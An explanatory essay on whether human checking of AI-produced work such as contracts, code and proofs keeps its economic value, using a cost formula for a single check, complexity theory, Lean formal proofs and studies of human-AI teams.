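# Does human judgment keep its economic value as a check on AI work?

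## What would it mean for human checking to keep its value?

Generative AI systems produce contracts, computer code, research reports and forecasts in seconds or minutes, often as well as a professional would. Somebody still has to decide whether to rely on the result, so a common reply to fears about automation is that machines will draft and people will earn a living by checking the drafts. This reply mixes a claim about what AI can do with a claim about what employers will pay for.

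Suppose an AI system drafts a supply contract in a minute, and a lawyer needs an hour to check it against the client's instructions, the law and the other documents in the deal. A one-minute draft is realistic. LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) describes a test of 13 AI tools against in-house commercial lawyers on 30 drafting tasks. The tools finished in seconds, while the lawyers took nearly 13 minutes per task. The best tool produced a reliable first draft 73.3% of the time, the best lawyer 70%, and the lawyers as a group 56.7%. Better tools have since replaced those. Almost all of the client's bill for the supply contract would be for the lawyer's hour, and the client might reasonably ask what the check adds.

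Generation is producing the work, which in this example is the draft. Verification, or checking, is deciding whether finished work is good enough to accept. Here, AI has cut the cost of generation to almost nothing but has not changed the cost of verification.

Writers on AI use "judgment" for two different things. Economists tend to mean deciding what is wanted. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, define it as the costly process of working out the payoffs of an action. In their example of credit card fraud, software can estimate how likely it is that a transaction is fraudulent, but the bank can't act sensibly on the estimate until someone has worked out how bad it is to refuse an honest customer and how bad it is to approve a thief. Other writers mean evaluation, the skill of telling whether a result meets the standard. Margondai, Rader and colleagues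 (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, call the two preference-setting and verification competence, and suspect that only evaluation fades without practice. In the contract, someone decides what is wanted when they conclude that the client can accept unlimited liability for data breaches but never for late delivery, and evaluates when they read clause 14 to see whether it caps liability for late delivery.

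In *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, Hill (2026) distinguishes a further activity, authorisation, in which someone with the right to commit the organisation decides there are sufficient grounds to do so. A lawyer who signs the contract authorises it, whether or not she has read it.

The claim that human checking will last can mean that people must check, that they check well, or that checking pays well, and none of these implies the others. A rule can require checks from people who are unable to do them. Green (2022), cited by Margondai and colleagues, surveyed 41 government policies requiring human oversight of algorithms and concluded that people largely cannot perform the oversight the policies call for. Such rules tend to produce nominal review, in which a person signs off without a real chance of finding the errors. That may keep someone in a job, but it does little for whoever relies on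 the work. Skill doesn't guarantee a good wage either. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that human capacity to verify is becoming the economy's scarce input, which would make it expensive. But if thousands of lawyers can check a contract equally well, competition will hold the fee near the cost of their time, however much the client gains.

### What one check is worth

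Whether a particular check is worth having is a matter of arithmetic:

value of one check = p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·R − c

Here p is the chance that the work is wrong, d is the share of errors the checker catches and fixes, and L is the loss from an error that gets through. Their product is the average loss the check prevents. The work is right with probability 1 − p, but the checker wrongly changes a share f of good work, at a cost of R each time. The last term, c, is the full cost of the check: the checker's time, the wait to find out whether the work was right, and any liability during that wait.

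Catching an error is valuable only if the checker can still do something about it. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) turns this into a general principle for choosing which AI outputs people should review, basing priority on whether the reviewer can fix the problem, its impact and the cost, as well as on how likely an error is. If a lawyer spots a flaw in a contract after both parties have signed, the check is worth less than the full p·d·L.

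In 1986 W. E. Deming, the American statistician of quality control, proposed a tipping point between inspecting every item and inspecting none: the cost of inspecting one item divided by the cost of a defect (described on Michel Baudin's blog, 2017). This is the formula above with a perfect inspector (d = 1, f = 0), for whom a check pays whenever p exceeds c/L. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a newer rule, for documents that software has read, which allows for fallible reviewers. Review pays only when q < 1 − r − c/L, where q is the chance that an item is correct before review and r is the chance that it is wrong after review. The rule combines missed errors and errors introduced by the reviewer in r. Separating them is useful here because, as AI improves, reviewers have fewer errors to miss but more correct work in which they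 could introduce errors.

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, let d = 0.6, L = $1,000, f = 0.05, R = $200 and c = $30, and suppose the AI system improves from one wrong draft in ten to one in fifty.

| Illustrative figures, per check | p = 0.10 | p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss prevented, p·d·L | $60.00 | $12.00 |
| Good work spoiled, (1 − p)·f·R | −$9.00 | −$9.80 |
| Cost of the check, c | −$30.00 | −$30.00 |
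| Value of the check | +$21.00 | −$27.80 |

(With every dollar amount multiplied by ten, the table would fit an hour of a lawyer's time at $300.) The checker's skill and effort are the same in both columns, but the check goes from a gain of $21 in the left column to a loss of $27.80 in the right. At the lower error rate, the check is profitable only if L exceeds about $3,300, since 0.02 × 0.6 × L must cover $39.80.

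With the same figures, leaving out c gives the most a client would rationally pay for the check, which falls from $51 to $2.20. Below an error rate of about 1.6%, the client should refuse even a free check, because the checker would do more harm than good. In experiments that Margondai and colleagues review, adding a person to a strong AI system has sometimes made the results worse.

Better AI therefore lowers p and with it the value of each check. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, finds the same tendency in a model where the checker chooses how long to look. In Lijo's example, a defect takes five minutes on average to find, ten to repair, and 600 to clean up if it escapes. A sensible checker would then spend about 12 minutes on a draft when 10% of drafts are defective, less than one minute at 1%, and no time below 0.85%. The exact times depend on an assumption about how people search,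 but for any pattern of search, a checker who believes that errors are rarer has no reason to look for longer.

However, someone has to check drafts to establish that errors are that rare. Lijo calculates that checking 352 drafts of one kind and finding no errors would be enough to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.85%. A new model or an unfamiliar type of contract would presumably require a new round of checks.

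Larger stakes raise the value of a check. If clients respond to better AI by trusting it with higher-stakes contracts, L can rise as fast as p falls, and in the example an L of about $5,100 would restore the original $21. Higher volume also helps, but only where contracts differ from one another. If a check is worth −$27.80 on every contract, a company has no reason to buy one, even with ten times as many contracts. But suppose a company that used to make 100 contracts a month, and had every one checked, now makes 1,000 at p = 0.02, and one in ten has $10,000 at stake. A check on each of those is worth about $80, so the company still buys 100 checks a month and leaves the other 900 contracts unchecked. *Queue & AI* (2026) models reviewers who have other drafts waiting, and derives a level of error risk below which a draft is not worth their time because checking it delays the others. In the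 formula above, that delay adds to c and so lowers the value of a check.

### What a lasting role would need

Human checking can be worthwhile on a single draft without supporting an occupation. To support one, a check must cost less than redoing the work, the person must add something that an AI check does not, someone must pay for the check, and there must still be people able to do it.

Lawyers have argued mostly about how much effort checking takes. *Caveat Lector* (2024), an early paper on language models in legal practice, held that lawyers must weigh the effort of verifying generated text against the effort of writing it the traditional way. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, goes further and hypothesizes that every gain in efficiency is met by a correspondingly greater burden of verification, so that AI will often be worth next to nothing to a lawyer. Slaw's *GenAI,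 the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner's reply, fairly objects that no new evidence supports this. The hypothesis is probably too strong for professional work as a whole. On GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks from 44 occupations, Lijo notes that an expert takes 404 minutes to do the work and 109 to review a result (the review figure is actually for grading, used as a proxy). Review therefore takes 27% as long as doing the work, which leaves a large saving, but the whole job cannot become more than about 3.7 times faster until review itself speeds up.

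The ratio varies with the task. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested AI tools on document work from financial services and concluded that a tool is worth its cost even when people review everything, provided that checking is much cheaper than producing, as when copying fixed fields out of a fund document. The tool is not worth its cost when checking costs nearly as much as deciding. Ahuja also found that the amount of checking depends on the tool's design. When a tool gave no indication of its confidence, people had to review 100% of its output. Requiring it to cite sources and state its confidence cut that to 49%, although in 3 of 20 configurations more than the permitted 1% of errors then got through. Features like these make human checking more efficient and reduce the paid hours of checking needed for a given amount of work.

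An AI checker may reduce errors further before a person sees the draft. Hill considers the possibility that machine evaluation becomes so cheap that organisations run it on everything, in which case the person checks only what is left. An AI checker that fixed four errors in five, and introduced none, would take p from 0.10 to 0.02 even if the drafting system did not improve, which is the move from the left column of the table to the right. The value of the human check then depends on whether the person catches errors that the machine missed. A lawyer who overlooks the same errors as the software has a d close to zero on those that remain, however many she catches in raw drafts. Catalini and colleagues think that AI checkers will share blind spots with the systems they check, which would leave errors for people to find.

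Whether a firm will pay for checking depends on how much of the loss it bears. Suppose the firm bears only $300 of the $1,000 loss in the example, and its customers bear the rest. At p = 0.10, the check is still worth $21 to the firm and its customers combined, but −$21 to the firm alone, so the firm will skip it. Catalini and colleagues expect this to become common as AI output outgrows the capacity to verify it, with firms keeping the gains from unchecked work and passing the risk on to others. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* reports that companies often ship AI-written code even though people can no longer realistically audit it line by line.

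Human checking has kept its value in legal practice because institutions make lawyers bear the loss when AI work is wrong. Courts have sanctioned attorneys for citing cases that AI made up, and *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) says attorneys now check AI-written briefs because failing to check costs them more than checking does. Clients can apply the same pressure. Yuvaraj, in University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), gives the example of Deloitte, which had to refund part of its fee to the Australian government over a report with alleged AI errors. Lawyers can also bill for checking. According to Ernie the Attorney, a blog on legal practice, the American Bar Association allows them to charge for time spent reviewing AI drafts, though not for time spent learning to use the tools.

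The value of human checking also depends on how many people can do it. The lawyer in the example can check a contract in an hour because she spent years writing contracts, and much of that work was routine drafting that an AI system would now do. Catalini and colleagues call the loss of this training the missing junior loop. People build expertise through routine work, so automating that work reduces the number who can later verify AI work. Such a shortage would raise the pay of the lawyers who can still check contracts, for as long as they keep working.

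## Is checking easier than producing, and for which tasks?

People who expect humans to earn a living by checking AI work usually assume that recognising a good answer takes less effort than producing one. Writers on AI use the term "generation-verification gap" for how much better or more easily someone can check an answer than produce it. The gap is wide for a sudoku and close to zero for a long sum, where the obvious check is to add the figures up again. It can even reverse for false claims, which may take a minute to write and an afternoon to refute. Computer scientists have the most exact account of the gap. Few paid jobs resemble the problems they study, but the reasons checking is easy or hard in those problems also apply to contracts and web pages.

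### Finding a solution and checking one

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly from scratch. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a computer that can solve a problem quickly can check a yes answer without evidence. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P, and it remains open.

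The standard example is 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem has variables that are each true or false, and a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". The question is whether any set of values makes every clause true at once. Three variables, x, y and z, allow eight combinations of values, and each of these seven clauses rules out exactly one of them:

| Clause | Combination it rules out |
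|---|---|
| x or y or z | all three false |
| x or y or not-z | only z true |
| x or not-y or z | only y true |
| x or not-y or not-z | only x false |
| not-x or y or z | only x true |
| not-x or y or not-z | only y false |
| not-x or not-y or z | only z false |

Suppose someone proposes that all three variables are true. The checker goes down the list of clauses, finds something true in each, and accepts the proposal after seven looks. Someone without the proposal might start with all three false and try seven combinations that fail before reaching the one that works.

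The difference hardly matters at this size, but each added variable doubles the number of combinations, while the check still takes one look per clause. With 300 variables and 1,200 clauses, the checker needs 1,200 looks, but there are about 2 × 10^90 combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Good algorithms skip most of the combinations, but on the hardest formulas every known algorithm still becomes vastly slower as the number of variables grows. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed in the early 1970s that a computer can quickly translate any problem in NP into 3-SAT, so a fast method for solving 3-SAT would give a fast method for all of them.

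Whether an answer is easy to check depends on what the solver provides. A checker who is told only that a solution exists has to repeat the whole search. Ahuja's results for document tools that cite their sources suggest that something similar holds in office work.

Theorists also had a working assumption about how hard the search is, the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time of at least 2^(cn) on formulas with n variables, for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Its running time is a power of the formula's size multiplied by 2^O(n · log log n / √log n), and that exponent eventually falls below any fixed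 fraction of n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another such algorithm, which an internal Claude model found on October 16 with no human input. A month later, John D. Cook reported a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

Solving 3-SAT is therefore faster than theorists had assumed, though nobody will notice the difference on a real computer. If constants are left out and logarithms are taken to base 2, the factor log log n / √log n is about 0.97 for a million variables and 0.66 for 2^100 variables. Stefan Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own settings that OpenAI's algorithm searches exhaustively on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula that large. Fortnow adds that the algorithm offers nothing new for problems such as finding a travelling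 salesman's shortest round trip, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

The episode does show how weak some of the evidence for the gap has been. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reprints a note from two years earlier on why theorists believe that P and NP differ. One reason is that many people have tried and failed to find a fast way to solve 3-SAT. Another, which the note's author finds more persuasive, is that a fast way to solve 3-SAT would also give a fast way to solve every other problem in NP. For two other conjectures about hard problems, the only evidence in the note was failed attempts, and both conjectures were disproved in October 2026.

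In November 2026 models at Anthropic and OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, which supports the gap between finding an answer and checking it. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the result as a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. It shows that any circuit of additions and multiplications that computes the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers, must grow faster than every fixed power of the table's size. P versus NP itself still needs new mathematical methods, according to Varun Kanade of Oxford, quoted in *两大AI公司同日公布"VP≠VNP"问题证明* (张, 2026). Most theorists expect finding to be harder than checking, but until someone proves it, the size of the gap for any given problem depends partly on which algorithms people and machines have found so far.

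### Where the advantage disappears

Add an eighth clause to the list above: not-x or not-y or not-z. It rules out the one combination that worked, so the problem now has no solution. A person who knows this has no single combination to show to a doubter. They need an argument that covers all eight, and most theorists believe that for large formulas there is often no short argument of that kind. (A checker who can question a more powerful prover has further options, which the theory of interactive proofs describes.)

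Most professional approvals resemble this harder problem. A lawyer can show that a contract is defective by finding one bad clause, but approving it implies that it contains no serious error anywhere. In 3-SAT, a solution is easy to approve only because the problem's clauses list everything it must satisfy. A lawyer has no such list of what a supply contract must do in every circumstance that might arise. If she reads for an hour and finds nothing wrong, she has some evidence that the contract is sound, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely she was to notice an error if there was one.

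Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can check, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Suppose such a program, H, existed. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then runs forever if H predicts that D will stop and stops if H predicts that D will run forever. H would be wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist. Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, so no general procedure can decide, for example, whether a program gives the right output for every input.

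Despite these theorems, many particular programs can still be checked. A buyer can also refuse any program that comes without a proof that it has the required property. Finding such a proof may be very hard, but checking one is mechanical if it is written out in full. This makes whoever produced the program responsible for finding the proof, and it works only for properties that someone has defined exactly.

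### Recognising what one cannot produce

The lawyer who checks contracts learned to do so by writing them. It may seem that a checker must always be able to do the work, but for at least one kind of AI system this is false. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, studied reward models, which score the answers of a language model so that training can favour the better ones. An implicit reward model takes its scores from the language model's own probabilities:

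r(x, y) = β · ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y to prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the same probability before training, and β is a positive constant. An answer scores well if training has made it more likely, so one might expect such a model to recognise correct answers only by learning to produce them.

Razin and colleagues proved that it need not. They count a reward model as a verifier with margin δ if every correct answer to a prompt scores at least δ more than every incorrect one. Such a verifier can exist even when, for every prompt,

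π(correct|x) ≤ π_ref(correct|x) · e^(δ/β)

The bound is possible because an answer's score depends on the ratio of its new probability to its original one. Suppose we multiply the probability of each correct answer by e^(δ/β), leave the incorrect answers alone, and rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to one. Each correct answer then scores exactly δ higher than each incorrect answer. If δ equals β and the model originally produced a correct answer once in a billion attempts, it now does so less than three times in a billion, so it is still useless for finding correct answers even though it ranks every one of them above every incorrect answer.

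Razin and colleagues compared checking with producing using Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a route only requires following it, while finding one is as hard as any problem in NP. They trained a small language model, Pythia-1B, on pairs of routes, one valid and one invalid. On networks it had not seen, the model scored the valid route higher 99.3% of the time. When they had it generate routes, it produced no valid ones, even for the networks in its training data.

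The theorem shows that such a verifier can exist, but not that training will usually find it. In the experiment, the model only had to rank two routes, whereas a reviewer often has one draft and must accept or reject it. Neither result is about people. The theorem removes the argument that a lawyer could not possibly learn to check contracts without ever drafting one, but it does not show that lawyers can learn this way.

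The generation-verification gap also has more than one source. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish at least three kinds:

- A factual gap is the difference between recalling a name and recognising it in a list.
- A computational gap is the kind that 3-SAT illustrates. Davidson and colleagues describe generating a solution as "provably harder" than checking one for many problems, which is too strong for problems like 3-SAT while P versus NP is open.
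- An aesthetic gap exists when people can see that Shakespeare's prose is brilliant but could not write it, and here there is no objective measure of who is right.

Checking a supply contract involves all three kinds of task. A clerk can recognise the supplier's correct name, a computer can confirm that a delivery timetable meets a list of constraints, and an experienced reader can tell that a clause is clumsy. But the client mostly wants to know whether the contract will protect them if something goes wrong. That is a prediction, which doesn't fit any of the three kinds well. Much expensive professional checking also depends on predictions like this.

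Davidson and colleagues also adjust for how common errors are when they measure how well someone checks. If one draft in ten is wrong, a person who approves everything without reading it gives the right verdict 90% of the time. The researchers therefore subtract the score that someone would get by always giving the more common verdict. By that standard, a checker has to be right more than 90% of the time to add anything, and more than 98% of the time if only one draft in fifty is wrong. The difficulty of checking also depends on how plausible the errors are. In the researchers' example, it is much easier to reject the claim that the capital of France is Banana than the claim that it is London. Language models tend to make plausible mistakes like the second.

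### What makes a check cheap in ordinary work

Outside computer science, checking is easiest when there is a test that someone can run. In 1966 L. J. Lander and T. R. Parkin published the equation 27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5, which refuted a conjecture that Leonhard Euler had made nearly two centuries earlier. They needed a computer search to find it, but anyone can confirm it with a calculator, without having to trust them.

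A test needs a standard that people agree on. Everyone accepts what it means for two numbers to be equal, but two good editors can disagree about whether an essay is finished, and a third editor's opinion does little to settle the question. The checker must also know the standard. A lawyer can't tell whether a delivery clause is acceptable, however well she reads it, if her client never told her how much delay they could tolerate.

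How easy work is to check also depends on feedback latency, the time between finishing the work and learning whether it was right. A programmer who runs a test learns within seconds, while a company that signs a ten-year lease may not know for most of the decade. Long latency adds to the cost of a check and makes checkers worse, since people who seldom find out whether they were right have little to learn from.

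Checking is also easier when a reviewer can spot an error without reading the rest of the document, as with a misspelled name. But clause 14 of a contract may be sound on its own but disastrous when combined with a definition on page 2. If every pair of clauses might conflict, a reviewer has 190 pairs to consider in a contract with 20 clauses and 780 in one with 40, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the work of checking.

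When work splits into parts, several people can check it at once, or one person can check a sample. An auditor can estimate how many of 10,000 invoices are wrong by checking a sample of 100, but reading a sample of sentences from a business plan would not show whether the plan is sound.

These features also help explain which tasks AI systems learn. In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed "verifier's rule", under which the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He considers a task verifiable when people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the results closely track quality, and checks can rank solutions rather than only pass or fail them. The mechanism is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers, an automatic check scores them, and training uses the scores to make the better answers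 more likely.

Verifier's rule is a generalisation from experience, and Wei states it only for tasks that are possible to solve. Being easy to check does not guarantee that a task will be solved. Mathematics has unusually clear standards, and in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems in the subject. But Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) points out that the AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given.

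If the rule is even roughly right, it weakens the case for a checking profession. Most of the features that let a person check a task quickly also let a computer check it without the person. The tasks that are quick to check would therefore be the ones where AI improves fastest and firms least need human reviewers. People still have to write the tests, and Wei notes that work done in advance, such as preparing an answer key or a set of test cases, can make a slow check fast. But a test written once can check a million answers, so the work of writing tests need not grow with the volume of AI output.

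Economists similarly sort goods by when the buyer learns their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson separated search goods, whose quality a buyer can inspect before paying, from experience goods, whose quality the buyer learns only by using them. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may not know even after using them. For example, a patient whose appendix was removed may be unable to tell whether the operation was necessary.

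The table applies these categories to AI output, starting with the work that takes the least effort to check relative to producing it. The order is approximate, so a particular contract may well be easier to check than a particular piece of software.

| Task | How someone checks the result | When errors show | Type of good for the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample in algebra | Put in the numbers and calculate | At once | Search |
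| Proof in a formal language | Run the proof checker and read the statement | When the run ends | Search, if the buyer understands the statement |
| Fixed fields copied from a fund document | Compare each field with the page | At once | Search |
| Change to a well-tested program | Run the tests and read the change | Minutes for what the tests cover, perhaps months for the rest | Part search, part experience |
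| Translation | A bilingual reader compares the texts | At once for that reader | Credence, if the buyer reads only one of the languages |
| Supply contract | Read it against the instructions, the law and related documents | When the parties fall out, if they ever do | Experience after a dispute, otherwise credence |
| New design for a web page | Show the old and new pages to visitors and count sales | After weeks | Experience |
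| Business strategy | Argue about it, then watch one company try it | After years, mixed up with luck | Mostly credence |

For the tasks in the last row, the quality of the work remains in doubt even after the final outcome is known. A company that follows a strategy and fails may have had a bad strategy or bad luck, and nobody can observe what would have happened under a different strategy.

A human check is itself often a credence good. When a lawyer returns a contract marked "approved", the client can't easily tell whether she spent an hour on it or signed it unread. If no dispute follows, the client still doesn't know. The quality of paid checking is therefore hard to judge, like that of the work it is meant to certify. This problem is worst for tasks towards the bottom of the table, where a computer is least able to replace the checker.

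### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematicians have gone furthest in making checking easier, but a proof on paper can take a lot of work to verify. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student on a handwritten manuscript until he felt he had checked every step. When his supervisor asked for the idea behind the proof, he had no answer. He gave up on fully understanding several other famous results and relied on their authors and on others who had hopefully read the papers.

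Lean, a programming language for mathematics, removes most of the labour of checking a proof. People or AI systems use it to write definitions, statements and proofs so precisely that a program called the kernel can check each step. If the kernel works correctly and accepts a proof, the statement follows from the axioms, regardless of whether the proof's author was human or careful.

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is a whole number greater than 2. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents took 11 days to write a complete proof of it in Lean. Anthropic counts 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code in the proof. According to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University lab whose members helped build the platform for the project, the proof is more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main library of Lean proofs.

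Nobody has to read those 13 million lines to know that the theorem is true. People still need to confirm that the final statement is Fermat's and that the proof assumes nothing improper. Anthropic reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and that a comparison program matched its statement to the one in Mathlib.

Mistakes in a theorem's statement can be hard to notice because they don't stop the proof from working. Suppose someone writing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean means to require that n is greater than 2, but accidentally also requires that n is less than 2. No number meets both conditions, so the statement makes no claim about any number. Lean would accept a very short proof of it, but that proof wouldn't help prove Fermat's theorem.

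An attentive student could check the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, but checking the statement of the classification of finite simple groups demands much more. Groups describe symmetry mathematically, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem lists them all: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups on at least five symbols, sixteen other infinite families, and 26 exceptions. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that produced a Lean version in 24 days, with about 43.1 million lines of code.

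To check that statement, a reader has to know whether the Lean definitions describe the right groups. One of the exceptions, the Monster, has about 8 × 10^53 elements, so nobody can inspect it directly. If a definition were subtly wrong, Lean could still accept a proof, but the list in the theorem would differ from the one mathematicians had in mind. Checking the definitions takes an expert in group theory, but it is far less work than reading 15,000 pages.

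Axiom's project also provides some evidence about human checking. The agents' work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, such as misprints and missing assumptions. But Axiom singled out 34 departures from the published record as significant. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found a problem in a published argument for one component, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and had to prove it by another route. The classification still holds, but these problems had remained in a literature that experts had written, refereed and used for decades.

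Szeider's note on the exponential time hypothesis contains an example of the new kind of check. Szeider read the Lean statement of OpenAI's result to see what it claimed, and took no position on whether the proof was correct. The statement expressed the intended result correctly, but with a weaker bound than the paper's main theorem. The difference was harmless because the weaker bound is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Lean's kernel could not have detected the difference, because it has no access to what the paper's readers think Lean has proved.

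The proof checker can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 that made a bogus proof of a few lines appear valid. Lean's developers have since fixed it. The bug does not show that Anthropic's long proof is wrong, but it does mean somebody has to check Lean itself. A few specialists can do that work for everybody, because it serves every proof checked in Lean.

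Accepting a proof no longer requires anyone to understand it. When 张 reported on the VP ≠ VNP proofs, no mathematician had yet checked all of Anthropic's proof by hand. The online repository Hexagon labels Anthropic's 3-SAT paper "Human understanding: some parts". Mathematicians will want to understand both results and may find work explaining them, but explaining a result is a different service from deciding whether it is true.

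Lean thus automates evaluation but leaves people to decide what is wanted. Other professions will find this hard to copy because it requires an exact statement of the goal that is much shorter than the work. A full description of what a payroll program should do, with every tax rule and exception, may be nearly as long as the program. For contracts, nobody has formally defined what it means to serve the client well.

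### When experience does not help

Where no proof checker exists, employers tend to rely on experienced people. This can work very badly, as it does in website design. Companies often compare two versions of a page with an A/B test, which shows each version to a random share of visitors and counts how many buy something or sign up. The people who run these tests also have opinions about which version will win, and an employer might reasonably ask them to review designs before a test or instead of one.

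Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, measured how good these opinions are. Fifteen practitioners, each with at least two years' experience running A/B tests, looked at screenshots from 50 past tests and picked the winner of each. Every test had a statistically significant result. The new page had won exactly 25 of them, so favouring new designs could not raise anyone's score. Dooskin excluded people who had studied the library the tests came from, and dropped answers where someone recognised a test.

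The practitioners were right 48.5% of the time, and 49.3% of the time when they were confident. Cohen's kappa between their picks and the real results was −0.03, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. A majority vote of all fifteen got 24 of the 50 right.

Yet the practitioners agreed with one another quite well, with an average kappa of 0.53 between pairs. They seem to have shared a theory of what makes a good page, but it did not predict what visitors would do. The standard formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) converts this agreement into a number of independent opinions, where n is the number of people and ρ is the correlation between their answers. With n = 15 and ρ = 0.54, the result is about 1.8 independent opinions.

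Dooskin works for Squoosh, a company that sells AI predictions of A/B tests and so gains if human experts look bad at making them. Dooskin calls the result exploratory. With only 50 tests, the data are compatible with a kappa anywhere from −0.24 to 0.17. Practitioners at work also know things that a screenshot leaves out, such as who visits the site and why. But an older contest that Dooskin cites points the same way. Ron Kohavi, a specialist in online experiments, had more than 200 practitioners predict the results of eight real tests, with a prize for six correct answers. Nobody won, and the average was 2.3. AI did not do much better on Dooskin's larger collection of 330 tests, where a Gemini model reached a kappa of 0.14.

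These practitioners had worked for years in a job where results come back within weeks, so slow feedback can't be the whole explanation. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that people develop reliable intuition only if their surroundings contain regular cues and they have a chance to learn them. A chess position contains such cues, but the look of a web page may contain too little information about how visitors will behave. If so, more years of practice would not help.

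An employer who pays for such a review gets nothing in return. In the formula for the value of a check, a reviewer who guesses catches half of the bad designs and rejects half of the good ones, so d and f are both 0.5. If half of all new designs are bad, and a wrongly rejected design costs as much as a wrongly accepted one, the gains and losses cancel and the check is worth −c. Hiring more reviewers only increases c. The reliable check is the A/B test itself, which takes a few weeks and loses some sales from visitors who see the worse page, but doesn't rely on anyone's opinion of the design.

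## How well do people check the work of AI?

The website practitioners in Dooskin's experiment had almost no skill at the judgment they were making. Most paid checkers are better at their work, but AI systems are now good at much of it too. A firm deciding whether to pay for a check therefore needs to compare the quality of the AI's work before and after a person reviews it, but few experiments make that comparison.

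Many studies measure human augmentation, which means that a person does better with AI than without it. This shows AI is useful to the worker. Human-AI synergy is a stricter standard, which requires the person with AI to do better than either would alone. When the AI alone does better than the person alone, a firm that gets augmentation without synergy would do better to use the AI's output unread.

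### What the experiments found on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, error and quality, so the researchers converted the results to a common scale called Hedges' g:

g = J · (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the average scores of the two groups, and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. J is a correction slightly below one that matters only in small samples. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the first group scored 2.3 points lower on average than the second. Researchers conventionally call a g of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

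Across 370 comparisons, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the people or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse (g = −0.54).

One of the pooled experiments shows the difference because it used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

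The formula for the value of a check shows how much better they need to be. If a missed error and a spoiled correct answer cost the same, a reviewer improves on the AI only when p·d is greater than (1 − p)·f, or

d / f > (1 − p) / p

If an AI is right 73% of the time, reviewers improve its accuracy only when they correct its errors at more than 2.7 times the rate at which they change its correct answers to wrong ones. The people judging birds met that threshold, but the people judging hotel reviews did not. If the AI is right 98% of the time, the threshold rises to 49 times.

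Most of the AI systems in these experiments were simple by today's standards. In October 2026, the same researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis* limited to generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The update covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53).

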